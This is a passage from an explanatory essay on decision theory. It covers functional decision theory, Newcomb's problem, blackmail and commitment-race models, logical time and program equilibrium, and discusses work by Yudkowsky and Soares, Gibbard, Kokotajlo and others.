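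According to *Open-minded updatelessness*, no rule can always both follow the policy that is best by the revised prior and rule out this kind of exploitation. The post favours following the best policy even though others will sometimes take advantage of it. That seems right with these figures, because Alice gives up $150 against a normal opponent but avoids a further loss of $950 against a crazy one.

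## Whether a choice can be located outside time

Most writers who appeal to an earlier standpoint assume that an agent chooses at a particular time, and then ask from which other time we should judge the choice. Functional decision theory (FDT) drops that assumption. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, an agent that decides is settling what its decision procedure outputs for a given input. They treat the procedure as a mathematical function, so its output has no date, just as the sum of two numbers has none. If the predictor makes her forecast at noon and the agent reaches for a box at six, both events depend on that same output.

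### Two calculators

Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both working out 6288 + 1048. If one displays 7336, you can be fairly sure that the other will too, even if they have different designs and no signal passes between them. It doesn't matter which finishes first. Neither display causes the other, but both depend on what the sum is. Yudkowsky and Soares say that when two physical systems compute the same function, the systems' behaviour *subjunctively depends* on that function.

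They distinguish subjunctive dependence from coincidence. If a calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo both happen to be pink, their colours don't depend on anything they share. If the Parisian owner had bought a green one, the one in Tokyo would still be pink. They treat causal dependence as a special case of subjunctive dependence. A scribe who writes down what the Paris calculator displays would have written something else if the display had been different. Calculators don't need a common history, such as human design, to agree. If humans and aliens had discovered arithmetic independently, their calculators would agree as well.

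A predictor who models the agent, whether in her head, in notes or on a computer, works through the same problem as the agent but finishes earlier, like one of two calculators given the same sum. The predictor and the agent therefore usually reach the same answer. A predictor who is right 99% of the time occasionally errs, as a calculator might if a cosmic ray hit its circuits.

A lesion that causes both cancer and a love of smoking computes nothing, so FDT ignores its correlation with the choice. To show that this case differs from Newcomb's problem, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine offering a CDT agent two binding precommitments: one to take one box, which takes effect before the prediction, and one not to smoke, which takes effect before the cancer spreads. The agent accepts only the first, because the second wouldn't improve its prospects. A causal theorist can explain this without any new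 kind of dependence, since the commitment to one-box comes in time to influence the predictor. If the predictor had made its prediction before the agent was born, the agent would refuse both commitments.

### The calculation for Newcomb's problem

An FDT agent starts with a diagram of what depends on what. In Newcomb's problem, one arrow runs from the output of its procedure to its act, and another from the output to the prediction. A further arrow runs from the prediction to the contents of box B. The act and the contents together determine the money. The agent then reasons as follows:

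1. Suppose that the procedure outputs "one box". Then the agent takes one box, B is full with probability 0.99, and the expected amount is $990,000.
2. Suppose instead that the procedure outputs "both boxes". Then the agent takes both, B is full with probability 0.01, and the expected amount is $11,000.
3. The procedure therefore outputs "one box".

These are the same two amounts that EDT arrives at, but by another method. Let E stand for the expected value of V, the money, and let do(…) mean setting something to a chosen value and changing only what lies downstream of it. Where the agent has made no observations, the theories maximise

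- EDT: E(V given that act = *a*);
- CDT: E(V given do(act = *a*));
- FDT: E(V given do(output of the procedure = *a*)).

EDT keeps every correlation between the act and the rest of the world. CDT changes only the physical act, which has no causal effect on box B, so the probability that the box is full stays the same. FDT changes the output of the decision procedure, on which both the act and the prediction depend.

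Nothing in this calculation travels from six o'clock back to noon, because both arrows start at the output, so an FDT agent can accept that information never travels backwards in time. It only refuses to imagine its own act changing while an accurate model of its procedure still gives the old answer. Yudkowsky and Soares think that the causal theorist's dominance argument requires imagining this. They compare it to imagining that a working calculator displays 3159 for 6288 + 1048 while the sum remains 7336.

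An FDT agent that follows this reasoning will be almost certain that it takes one box, and so 99% sure that B is full. It still doesn't take both, because to consider doing so it has to suppose that its procedure outputs "both boxes", and on that supposition B is probably empty. This reasoning is consistent, though a causal theorist will say that the agent is asking the wrong question. Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect dominance to settle the dispute, since each theory has its own version of dominance. If one holds fixed the link between the procedure and the prediction, switching from one box to two leaves the agent with less money.

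A single undated output can also settle what an agent does on many dates. Suppose that getting fit is worth $1,000,000 to an agent and takes 36 visits to the gym, and that each visit it skips is worth $1,000. A CDT agent skips today's visit, because going today wouldn't make its later selves go. An FDT agent reasons that if nothing relevant distinguishes this week from the next, its procedure will give the same output every time. It is then choosing between all 36 visits and none, so it goes without needing a contract or pill, and ends up $964,000 better off than if it had skipped them all. But if it is tired this week and expects to be rested next week, the inputs differ, and it could skip today without that implying it will skip later visits.

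Gary Drescher, in *Good and Real* (2006), and Wolfgang Spohn, in a 2012 paper on why causal decision theorists should one-box, reached similar results earlier. Cooper and colleagues place both in the same family as FDT. In these views, the decision to one-box influences what is in box B in some sense that is more than evidential, and the agent is upstream of both its act and the prediction. The views differ about what exactly is upstream. Spohn holds that the player has in effect already decided when the predictor makes her forecast, so his account needs a decision made by that time, whereas FDT needs only a function that the predictor can work out. Drescher's transparent boxes fit FDT's account well because his predictor asks what the agent would do on seeing both boxes full, which is a question about the decision procedure's output for one input.

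### An output that the procedure cannot give

If a procedure returns "one box" for a certain input, it is logically impossible for it to return "both boxes" for that input, just as it is impossible for 6288 + 1048 to be 3159. Yet an FDT agent has to work out what would follow if it did. Philosophers call such a supposition a *counterpossible*. In classical logic everything follows from a contradiction, so from "my procedure outputs both boxes" the agent could derive both that B is empty and that B is full. It needs a principled way to pick the sensible conclusion.

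Yudkowsky and Soares find that the agent can't avoid the problem by asking what would happen if it used a different procedure, even though a different procedure could output "both boxes". The predictor modelled the procedure the agent actually has. To connect the imagined act with the prediction, the agent must suppose that the predictor's model of the old procedure gives the new procedure's answer, which brings back the impossible supposition.

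Yudkowsky and Soares regard the difficulty as technical. They point out that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. The comparison works for an agent that hasn't yet worked out its own output, but less well for one that is almost sure what it will do, which resembles a mathematician asking what would be different if a proved theorem were false. Yudkowsky and Soares think this question makes sense too, and suggest that elliptic curves would have different properties if Fermat's last theorem were false. They add that the agent needs to answer only narrow questions, such as how this predictor's forecast would change, and that people seem to answer these fairly well.

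Their equations don't solve the problem, because they require the agent to be given its diagram at the start, much as a CDT agent needs a diagram of causes. The computer scientist Judea Pearl has shown how to learn causal diagrams from observation and experiment, but nobody had a corresponding method for logical dependence. Yudkowsky and Soares call finding one perhaps the largest open problem for FDT. In 2023, MacDermott and colleagues wrote that we can't yet say, "even in principle", how an FDT agent could find out what it needs to know.

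FDT's recommendation can depend on whether the agent's model includes an arrow from the output of its decision procedure to the prediction, and nobody has a general rule for when to draw that arrow. Cassandra, the game-show oracle, asks only whether the contestant studies philosophy. She doesn't work through the contestant's reasoning, so her forecast seems merely correlated with the choice, as the lesion is with smoking in the smoking lesion problem. But if she relies on how other students chose, and they reasoned just as the contestant does, then her forecast partly reflects the output of the same procedure. An FDT agent takes one box if its model includes the arrow and both if it doesn't.

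Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that CDT has a similar difficulty. In a deterministic world, a CDT agent can perform only one act, and it too decides by imagining acts it can't perform. Anyone who objects that an agent can't control what a function outputs should therefore also object that a deterministic agent can't control what its body does.

Death in Damascus, with Death as a perfect predictor, has been used to show how CDT's impossible suppositions can lead to a bad choice. Someone offers a man choosing between two cities a truly random coin for $1. Death can't foresee how it will land, so using it would give him a 50% chance of survival. A CDT agent treats Death's location as independent of its own choice, so whatever probability it assigns to Death being in Damascus, it thinks at least one city offers a 50% or better chance of survival. It therefore refuses to pay for the coin and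 goes to a city where Death is certain to be waiting.

This is a strong case against CDT, but it only partly answers the worry about counterpossibles. An FDT agent has to suppose something logically inconsistent, while a deterministic CDT agent supposes something logically consistent that the past and the laws of nature rule out.

### Has the bear already been released?

If the prediction depends on an output that has no date, an event can happen before a choice and still depend on it. Critics of FDT find this hard to accept when the agent has already seen the event. In one story that circulates online, for example, an emperor enjoys watching his pet bear hunt people. A captive who runs has a 25% chance of escaping among the trees. Captives who don't run spoil the bear's training, so the emperor prefers to let them go. You shout that you will stand still. The emperor, who reads faces with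 99% accuracy, replies that you won't, adds that he would have freed you if it had been true, and opens the cage. You must then decide whether to run.

Functional decision theory (FDT) recommends standing still. Critics answer that the problem begins with the cage open, so you are not in the world where the emperor kept it closed, and standing still won't put you there. They make the same objection to refusing to pay after receiving a blackmail letter.

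Defenders reply that this confuses which event came first with which depends on the other. The emperor opened the cage because of what you would do. If you had been going to stand still, he would have foreseen that and kept the cage closed.

An emperor who never made mistakes would favour the defenders, because no one who would stand still would ever see the cage open. The critics' picture of someone standing patiently in front of a charging bear would then describe an impossible event. With 99% accuracy, it can happen:

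| | You would stand still | You would run |
|---|---|---|
| The emperor reads you correctly (99%) | Freed | Hunted, with a 25% chance of escape |
| The emperor misreads you (1%) | Killed | Freed |
| Overall chance of survival | 99% | 25.75% |

Of 1,000 people who would stand still, the emperor frees 990 and misreads ten. The defenders' explanation is false for those ten. The cage is open because the emperor made a mistake, and it would have been open whether or not they stood still. Running would give each of them a 25% chance. The critics are right about these ten, but they don't explain why people who would run face the bear 99 times as often as people who would stand still.

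When the predictor is imperfect, someone who would stand still remains much less likely to meet the bear, but standing still no longer guarantees that the cage was closed. FDT recommends standing still despite the ten deaths because the procedure's output affects all 1,000 cases. It recommends taking the box with the bomb for the same reason. The recommendation to stand still doesn't require 99% accuracy, since standing still gives the better overall chance of survival whenever the emperor reads more than about 57% of people correctly.

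A captive who sees the cage open should also doubt their own resolve. If as many people would stand as would run, 99% of those who see it open will run.

Those who defend choosing from outside time have another argument. If an agent treats a certain kind of event as settled once it has happened, anyone who knows this can arrange such an event and profit from the agent's response. Yet some of these defenders suspect that an agent must treat something as logically prior to its choice, which seems right. If a procedure has to add 6288 and 1048 before it can decide, the sum can't depend on the decision. The presence of termites is prior to the choice in much the same way, which is why FDT recommends against paying the predictor who writes about them. Nobody has given a general rule for what counts as prior, and it is hard to see how anyone could without the missing method for drawing diagrams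 of what depends on what.

### An agent that may be the prediction

Causal theorists can recommend one-boxing without appealing to undated outputs. If the predictor works by simulating the agent, someone who seems to be facing two boxes doesn't know whether it is six o'clock and the boxes are already filled, or noon and they are inside the predictor's computer. At even odds, one-boxing has a 50% chance of gaining the real agent $1,000,000 and a 50% chance of costing it $1,000, for an expected advantage of $499,500. One-boxing is better whenever the probability of being the simulation is above 1 in 1,001, which is close to the threshold in Weber's model of a predictor who may still change the box.

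As Cooper and colleagues point out, the simulation argument works differently from FDT. An agent that may be a simulation influences either the prediction or the physical act, but not both, while an FDT agent influences both at once. Every choice in the simulation argument still has a date and ordinary forward effects, but the agent doesn't know the date.

They then consider a predictor with 75% accuracy. She might toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, she fills B at random, and is right half the time. If it lands tails, she simulates the agent, and is always right. Her overall accuracy is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.75. How likely is it now that the agent is a simulation?

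The question has the same structure as the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which a sleeper wakes once or twice depending on a coin toss and can't remember any earlier waking. *Halfers* argue that the agent would face the boxes however the coin landed, so the probability of tails stays at 1/2. They divide this equally between the two copies that exist after tails, one real and one simulated, so the agent is simulated with probability 1/4. *Thirders* give equal weight to the agent's three possible positions: real after heads, real after tails and simulated after tails. For them, the agent is simulated with probability 1/3.

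One-boxing wins either way, by $249,250 for halfers and about $332,667 for thirders. The same method covers other levels of accuracy if the predictor uses a biased coin:

| Accuracy | Gain from one-boxing, for halfers | Gain from one-boxing, for thirders |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | $489,490 | $494,444 |
| 75% | $249,250 | $332,667 |
| 51% | $9,010 | $18,627 |
| 50.05% | −$499.50 | $0 |

Thirders switch to one box at exactly the accuracy at which EDT does, 0.5005. This is no accident. In 1997 the economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein proved that if all of the dependence runs through exact copies, CDT combined with thirding always permits the policy that is best beforehand. (It permits a policy if an agent that expects to follow the policy has no causal reason to depart from it.)

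Many predictors don't run simulations, and Cooper and colleagues ask how far the result extends to them. They let the agent choose at random with whatever probabilities it likes, and study how the predictor's behaviour varies with those probabilities. Their main findings are these:

- One can replace the predictor exactly with a fixed number of simulated choices only if the relation is a polynomial that one can write without negative coefficients. A relation involving a square root, for example, has no such replacement.
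- If the relation is smooth enough to have a derivative everywhere, one can still construct beliefs about where the agent is under which CDT permits the best policy.
- If the relation can jump, there is at least one problem in which no reasonable beliefs of this kind make CDT permit the best policy.

"Reasonable" here means that the agent gives some probability to being any exact copy that might exist, expects its choice to affect what that copy does, and gives no probability to being in a situation that never arises. Nozick's rule that box B stays empty if the predictor expects the agent to toss a coin creates a jump in the payoff, since an agent 99.9% likely to take one box gets nothing and one certain to do so gets the million. The proof uses a different problem, so it doesn't show that the approach fails for Nozick's rule. The positive results also require each simulated or predicted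 choice to be random independently of the others, and Cooper and colleagues show that this condition can't be dropped.

CDT can permit the best policy without recommending it. Suppose a blackmailer's letter demands $1,000 to prevent a loss of $1,000,000. The blackmailer first simulates the agent receiving the letter, and sends the real one only if the simulated agent pays. An agent that expects always to refuse concludes that it must be the simulation, because the real agent would never get a letter. It refuses, and no letter is sent. But an agent that expects always to pay thinks it is equally likely to be real or simulated. Refusing would save $1,000 if it is simulated and lose an extra $999,000 if it is real, so it pays. Each policy is consistent with CDT for an agent that expects to follow it, and CDT gives no reason to prefer refusing, which is the better policy.

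Cooper and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which a drug causes a bank robber and her twin to make the same decision twice. CDT permits the robber to cooperate never, about 36% of the time, or about 88% of the time. The 88% policy is the best one available, and the 36% policy is the worst.

The approach is also hard to believe when the predictor reads DNA or asks a single question, because nothing in her method seems able to wonder whether it is the agent. Cooper and colleagues suggest that an agent might identify with anything that is certain to act exactly as it does. Someone who accepts this is close to accepting FDT, because the function then matters rather than whether anyone is running a simulation.

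### When the prediction follows the choice

Wolpert and Benford (2010), in *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?*, remove dates from the problem in another way, by describing it with probabilities alone. They call the two sides of the dispute "Fearful" and "Realist". Fearful assumes the predictor fixes how likely each prediction is given each choice, and the player fixes only how likely each choice is. If the predictor is accurate, Fearful should take one box. Realist assumes the player can make the choice independent of the prediction, and the predictor fixes only how likely each prediction is. Realist should take both boxes.

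These assumptions conflict. Suppose that the predictor is right with probability *a* whatever the player does, and that the player takes both boxes with probability *z*. If the choice were independent of the prediction, the odds of taking both would be the same after either prediction:

*az* / [(1 − *a*)(1 − *z*)] = (1 − *a*)*z* / [*a*(1 − *z*)]

Unless *z* is 0 or 1, meaning the player always does the same thing, this simplifies to *a*² = (1 − *a*)², which is false for any accuracy above one half. For example, if the accuracy is 99% and the player takes both boxes half the time, the player takes both after 99% of the predictions of "both" and after only 1% of the others. Wolpert and Benford conclude that Newcomb's question is incomplete, and that it has a single correct answer once we say which of the two games the player is in.

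Wolpert and Benford's analysis has no variable for time, so it applies equally if the "prediction" comes after the choice. In that case, Fearful worries that the predictor may be able to see the choice, while Realist believes he can hide it completely, so the predictor can only guess. Wolpert and Benford think reversing the order makes it much clearer how different the two assumptions are.

Wolpert and Benford are right that the date makes no difference to the probabilities. But most causal theorists aren't Realists in their sense. They accept that choices and predictions go together, and deny only that the choice *causes* the prediction. This denial is false in some versions where the prediction comes after the choice. If the predictor learns the choice at seven by looking at what the player did at six, the choice causes the payment, and CDT recommends taking one box. If at seven she consults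 only a brain scan from noon, CDT still recommends taking both. These two versions can have the same probabilities and dates, but they differ in causal structure, which Wolpert and Benford leave out because they consider causality too controversial to rely on.

### Is there still a decision to make?

Some recent writers go further and say that someone whose act a predictor has accurately foreseen no longer has a decision to make. They compare this person to a program that you submit to play Newcomb's game for you. A skilled programmer reads the code, works out what it will do and fills the boxes accordingly. One-boxers and two-boxers would both submit a program that takes one box, and nobody asks what the program ought to choose while it is running. These writers say a person likewise makes their last decision before the brain scan and only carries it out at six o'clock.

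A related argument holds that if we can't beat Newcomb's predictor, we aren't choosing freely, so it makes no sense to ask what we should choose. Suppose someone bets you $100,000 that they can predict a day ahead which side of the bed you will get out of, and they are right more than 75% of the time for a month. You were trying to prove them wrong and failed, so apparently you weren't choosing freely.

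A scan doesn't determine the act. If the world is deterministic, the act was already determined before the scan, and so was the decision to submit a one-boxing program. A rule that excludes decisions once the act is determined therefore excludes all of them, including the earlier one it was meant to keep. If the world is not deterministic and the predictor is right 99% of the time, the act is still partly open even after the scan.

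Defenders of FDT add that a procedure with a fixed output still has to run. Even if you already know that 71 + 12 is 83, a calculator must do the sum before it can display the answer. Likewise, the agent can't look up its own decision in advance. A sufficiently contrary agent who was told the forecast could do the opposite, so the agent still has to decide, despite what the predictor knows.

Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, also keeps the decision but argues that determinism changes how to make it. One of his examples comes from the philosopher Arif Ahmed. You are certain that everything you do is determined, and you can either raise your arm or not. Let P be the claim that yesterday's state of the universe, together with the laws of nature, guarantees that you will not raise it. Each option is also a bet on P:

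| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise your arm | Win $10 | Lose $1 |
| Don't raise it | Win $1 | Lose $10 |

You can't influence the state of the universe yesterday or the laws of nature, and raising your arm is better by $9 whether P is true or false, so CDT recommends raising it. But if you raise your arm, P must be false and you lose $1, while if you leave it down, P must be true and you win $1. Kment agrees with Ahmed that you should leave your arm down.

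He proposes that you evaluate your options by EDT on the assumption that facts outside your causal influence determine your act, and by CDT on the assumption that they don't. You then average the two results, weighted by how likely you think each assumption is. Let *d* be your probability that such facts determine your act. If Newcomb's predictor is 99% accurate under both assumptions, the value of one-boxing minus the value of two-boxing is *d* × $979,000 − (1 − *d*) × $1,000. One-boxing therefore has the higher value when *d* exceeds about 0.1%.

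Kment says his account gives the same answer as standard CDT in some versions of Newcomb's problem but not in others. Unlike FDT, it never requires working out what would follow if a function gave an impossible output. But it makes the right choice depend on a question about physics that most people have never settled, and a small doubt about the answer can outweigh the extra $1,000.

### Two separable ideas in FDT

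MacDermott and colleagues use *mechanised causal graphs* to show that FDT's recommendations come from two ideas that needn't go together. In an ordinary causal graph, each variable stands for something like an act, a prediction or a sum of money. A mechanised graph adds a second variable for each of these, representing the rule that governs it. The rule that governs the agent's act, called the *decision rule*, is the agent's policy. In Newcomb's problem, an arrow runs from this rule to the rule that governs the predictor's prediction.

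One question the diagrams address is whether a decision theory is updateless or, in MacDermott and colleagues' term, *updateful*, meaning that the agent chooses an act in light of what it has seen. To be updateless, an agent has to choose a whole decision rule and also set its observations aside, because choosing a rule while taking the observations as given usually leads to the same act as choosing an act directly.

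The other question is what counts as an effect of the choice. Evidential theories include everything the choice is evidence for, causal theories include physical effects, and functional theories include both physical and logical effects. A prisoner's dilemma between two agents that run the same source code shows the difference. A physical change to how the code runs in one agent can leave its twin unchanged, but if one imagines the code running differently wherever it runs, the twin changes too.

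Combining the answers gives six theories:

| | Newcomb's problem | B transparent and full | Prisoner's dilemma with a twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| CDT | Both boxes | Both boxes | Defect |
| Updateful FDT | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | One box | One box | Defect |
| FDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |

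Updateless CDT recommends leaving the $1,000 behind even when the agent can see the million, so an agent can do this without an unusual view of causation. Updatelessness is not enough to make a causal agent cooperate with its twin, because the agent must also count the twin's choice as an effect of its own. MacDermott and colleagues know of no earlier description of updateful FDT, but they think it resembles Spohn's theory.

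What updateless CDT recommends in Newcomb's problem depends on whether the agent's decision rule affects the prediction. In a physical causal diagram, there is an arrow from the rule to the prediction only if the predictor examined something the rule could influence. If she worked from the agent's DNA at birth, there is no arrow, and updateless CDT recommends taking both boxes. FDT can keep the arrow if her method amounts to working out what the agent's procedure outputs. Updatelessness therefore addresses what the agent learns before choosing, but a causal theorist must also accept logical effects to avoid requiring that the rule be in place before the predictor gets her information.

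The diagrams also show why Drescher's version of the transparent problem, unlike Gibbard and Harper's, doesn't have to exclude agents who would falsify every forecast. Drescher's predictor forecasts part of the agent's decision rule rather than the agent's act, so the diagram contains no loop. MacDermott and colleagues recommend describing all accurate predictions this way.

Updateless EDT gives the same answers as FDT in all three columns. It needs only the probabilities of outcomes given each decision rule, which one could in principle estimate by observing similar agents, so nobody has to say what would follow from an impossible output. MacDermott and colleagues think it is probably an adequate substitute for FDT. The two theories seem to give different answers only in problems such as the smoking lesion, which some philosophers suspect is badly defined.

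## When two parties each try to commit first

An agent can work out its best policy only if it knows how others will respond to each policy it could adopt. Newcomb's predictor follows a fixed rule for filling box B, so her response is easy to work out. The blackmailers in Retro Blackmail and Mechanical Blackmail want money, but they also respond in a fixed way, by leaving alone anyone they expect to refuse. A blackmailer could instead commit to carrying out his threat however he expects his victim to respond. If the victim can also commit to refusing, each wants the other to adapt.

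### The Baron and the Countess

The forum post *The Blackmail Equation*, which retells a model of Yudkowsky's, describes a Countess who has had an affair with a Baron. He can reveal the affair or keep silent, and she can pay him or refuse. Disclosure costs each of them 100 units of value, and a payment moves 10 units from her to him. The Baron's result comes first in each pair:

| | She pays | She refuses |
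|---|---|---|
| He keeps silent | (10, −10) | (0, 0) |
| He reveals the affair | (−90, −110) | (−100, −100) |

Once she has acted, silence is always better for him by 100. A Baron who will decide afresh at that point therefore can't make a believable threat. He has to commit beforehand to a *tactic*, which says what he will do after each of her choices. He has four, and only one of them gives her a reason to pay:

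| The Baron's tactic | Her best reply | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Keep silent if she pays, reveal if she refuses | Pay | (10, −10) |
| Keep silent either way | Refuse | (0, 0) |
| Reveal if she pays, keep silent if she refuses | Refuse | (0, 0) |
| Reveal either way | Refuse | (−100, −100) |

He chooses blackmail, the tactic in the top row. Because she pays, he never has to carry out the threat, so it doesn't matter how much doing so would hurt him. According to *The Blackmail Equation*, he could just as well threaten to burn down his own palace too. But the harm to himself is irrelevant only if he is sure she will pay. If she refuses with probability *q*, his expected payoff from the threat is (1 − *q*) × 10 − *q* × 100, which is negative when *q* is above 1/11, or about 9%.

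For the threat to succeed, things have to happen in this order:

1. The Baron finds out how the Countess makes decisions, and in particular that she will treat his tactic as settled and do what is best for her given it.
2. He commits to the tactic and can't drop it later.
3. She learns of the tactic and believes that he will stick to it.
4. She pays or refuses.
5. He learns what she did, and keeps silent or reveals the affair.

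*The Blackmail Equation* calls the Baron's position a "superior epistemic vantage", and Omega has the same position in Newcomb's problem. Omega's rule depends on what you do, but you can't make your choice depend on whether Omega adopts the rule.

The Countess could also take the Baron's position. Disclosure would hurt him as much as her, so she could demand 10 units from him with the same threat. She could also commit to refusing. If he learns that she will refuse whatever he does, his best tactic is to keep silent, and both end up with 0. But if he has committed to the threat and she has committed to refusing, each wrongly assuming that the other will adapt, each loses 100.

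Parfit describes both dispositions in *Reasons and Persons*, among people who can't deceive each other. A "threat-fulfiller" with a bomb enslaves the only other person on a desert island. The slave frees himself by becoming a "threat-ignorer", whom it would be pointless to threaten. Parfit remarks that the slave-owner was foolish not to have threatened that he would ignore any such change, so the slave's freedom depends on who thought of his move first. Later the owner absent-mindedly threatens to explode the bomb unless he is given a coconut, the former slave refuses, and both die. Parfit holds that it was rational to become a threat-ignorer but irrational to refuse to hand over the coconut. He says much the same about becoming trustworthy and then paying the driver.

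### Does either of them commit first?

Readers of *The Blackmail Equation* disagreed about whether it matters who commits first. One wrote that whoever precommits first wins. A vow by the Countess is useless once the Baron has publicly committed to his threat, because he will reveal the affair anyway. Her vow helps only if he knows about it before he makes the threat. If all commitments are public, a threat from him therefore shows that she hadn't committed.

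Another replied that nobody commits first, because an agent's source code already determines how it will respond to every situation. What people call a commitment only reveals a disposition the agent already had. If the Countess is disposed to refuse, a Baron who can read her code won't threaten her, even if she never made a vow. A third reader concluded that whenever you wish you had committed to something, you should just do it. Yudkowsky and Soares say much the same about agents who never committed.

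Suppose the Baron and the Countess reason in the same way. If the first to commit wins, both will hurry, and the winner is the one whose commitment reaches the other in time. If each commits before learning of the other's commitment, each loses 100. If neither has committed, both can follow the third reader's advice and do what they wish they had committed to doing. The Countess then refuses and the Baron carries out his threat, so each again loses 100.

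The third reader expected the Baron to see the Countess's disposition in her code and give up. But she could just as well see his disposition and pay. So removing the dates from the story doesn't determine which party has to take the other's disposition as given.

The reader who defended the importance of order in the longest exchange stated the claim more carefully. A commitment's power depends on whether the other party learns of it while still able to make its own, not on the time at which it was made. Giving in "just this once" then looks reasonable to that party, and if it still wouldn't give in, it had in effect already committed.

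Gibbard's *Weakly Self-Ratifying Strategies* (1992) explains what goes wrong when both parties reason as though they were moving first. Gibbard accepts that a player's strategy should do best against the opponent's best reply to it. In Chicken, both strategies meet this requirement, since driving on is best against someone who swerves, and swerving is best against someone who drives on. He rejects ranking strategies by how well each does against the opponent's best reply to it. Driving on always ranks higher that way, because the best reply to it is to swerve, while the best reply to swerving is to drive on. Two drivers who both choose by this ranking will therefore both drive on and crash.

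According to Gibbard, the rule rests on confusing two thoughts. Players who know each other to be rational may reasonably think "If I am going to drive on, he expects me to," but it doesn't follow that "If I were to drive on, he would have expected it." Gibbard compares this to the case of someone who is owed $58 + $67 and is good at arithmetic. They can be sure that whatever answer they reach will be right, but they would be foolish to write $130 because it is more than $125.

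An FDT agent will accept the second thought if the opponent is modelling its decision procedure. The Baron relies on the same thought when he assumes the Countess will know whichever tactic he picks. This works because she adapts to him, but it fails if she makes the same assumption about him.

### The race

The danger is greater when agents can foresee it. *The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) argues that they may rush to commit before they know enough to commit wisely. The argument concerns *consequentialists*, in the narrow sense of agents that consider only the expected consequences of their actions and don't care whether someone's past misbehaviour created their options. Such agents are "bullies" who threaten anyone who seems likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate, and "cowards" who give in to credible threats unless their reputation matters enough. Each of two such agents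 therefore gains by committing before it learns what the other has committed to.

Trying to commit first can go wrong. Suppose the Baron and the Countess each think there is a 5% chance that the other has already committed, and each expects that, if they wait, the other will commit.

| | Commit now | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| The Baron expects | 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5 | 0 |
| The Countess expects | −0.05 × 100 = −5 | −10 |

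Both commit, and each loses 100. If they had known that they were reasoning alike, they would have seen that 5% was far too low. But each prefers to hold back if it expects the other to commit, and to commit if it expects the other to hold back, so knowing that they reason alike doesn't tell them which one should give way.

An agent can learn about an opponent just by thinking. If the Countess works out that someone in the Baron's position would probably have bound himself, she already has a reason to pay before any letter arrives. She may therefore prefer to commit to refusing before she thinks about him. Kokotajlo points out that such agents would do better as a group if they all learned more first, but each does better by committing early. Becoming updateless is like making many commitments at once, based on whatever the agent believes at the time.

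Even defensive commitments can clash. Kokotajlo imagines two artificial agents that each resolve to punish bullying, but define it differently. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have got. To see how these differ, suppose that two parties can divide $100, but Bob can keep at most $50 and Alice can keep it all:

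| | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | $50 | $50 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | $66.67 | $33.33 |

If Alice insists on $66.67 and Bob insists on $50, meeting both demands would take $116.67. Each has promised to fight bullies and sees the other as one.

Kokotajlo isn't sure this is a serious problem. People mostly avoid such disasters, partly because they have reputations to protect and partly because they are bad at binding themselves. For example, as a toddler, a friend of Kokotajlo's used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her sweets, but she couldn't have carried out the threat. Kokotajlo worries that artificial agents that can rewrite their own code would find it much easier to make and prove extreme commitments.

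### Logical time

Kokotajlo warns that "first" and "later" in such a race refer to the order in which agents learn about each other as they reason, not to clock time. An agent gives way to the commitments it has learned of by the time it chooses. Demski's *In Logical Time, All Games are Iterated Games* (2018) describes this order as *logical time*, an idea Scott Garrabrant had mentioned in an earlier post. If a chess player imagines moving a bishop, foresees defeat and makes another move, the real move is logically later than the imagined game because it depends on how that game went.

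An agent that reasons about another is logically later than the one it reasons about. Newcomb's predictor is therefore logically later than the choice she predicts, even if she predicted it a century earlier. The Countess is logically later than the Baron's tactic because she responds to it, but the Baron is logically later than her general way of making decisions, which he studied before choosing the tactic.

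In Chicken each player wants to be earlier, but in ampeh, a Ghanaian children's game, each wants to be later. Gibbard describes two robots playing it. Both jump and land on one foot, and Amma tries to land on the same foot as Akua, who tries to avoid a match. Each can read the other's program, and neither can choose at random. If both could predict each other in time, Amma would always match and Akua would always avoid a match, which is impossible. So at least one of them can't work out the other's move in time, even though it has all the information.

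Logical time may also contain loops. According to Demski, agents can often predict each other fairly well from how similar agents behave in similar situations, though any prediction that doesn't run the whole computation could be wrong. Demski offers logical time only as an informal aid to intuition. It helps describe a commitment race but doesn't determine who wins. A theory can place a specific calculation before a single agent's decision, but when two agents reason about each other, each can try to make the other's reasoning depend on its own.

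An agent can avoid having to respond to the other party's commitment by refusing to observe it. In Chicken, a blindfolded driver can't respond to an opponent who throws out the steering wheel, so an opponent who knows about the blindfold gains nothing by throwing it out. If both drivers wear blindfolds, neither has this reason to throw out the wheel, but they can still crash.

The forum post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* recommended a version of this in 2025, advising each side not to simulate the other until it has committed. Its author soon found a potentially fatal flaw in the argument. The more modest revised claim is that if both sides race and their demands overlap slightly, the method may keep the overlap from causing a disaster.

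### Commitments that depend on the other's policy

Each party could make its commitment conditional on the other's, instead of ignoring it. In AXRP's *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), a podcast interview, Oesterheld explains a model in which each player submits a program to play a game, and each program receives the other's code as input. A program could cooperate only if the other looks cooperative, or only if the fifth character of the other's code is an "a".

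In a prisoner's dilemma, a player might submit a program that cooperates exactly when the other program will cooperate with it. Defecting against it gains nothing, and neither player has to move first. However, two programs that each run the other before answering will never finish. The model Baron and Countess in *The Blackmail Equation* can get stuck in such loops with unfamiliar opponents. Programs that look for a proof that the other will cooperate can avoid the loop.

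This works well in the prisoner's dilemma because both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection and can easily agree to aim for it. DiGiovanni, in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023), distinguishes such problems from bargaining, where there may be several outcomes that neither side can improve on without hurting the other, and each side insists on a different one. Alice and Bob may both want a deal, but programs that accept any fair deal don't help them if they disagree about what is fair.

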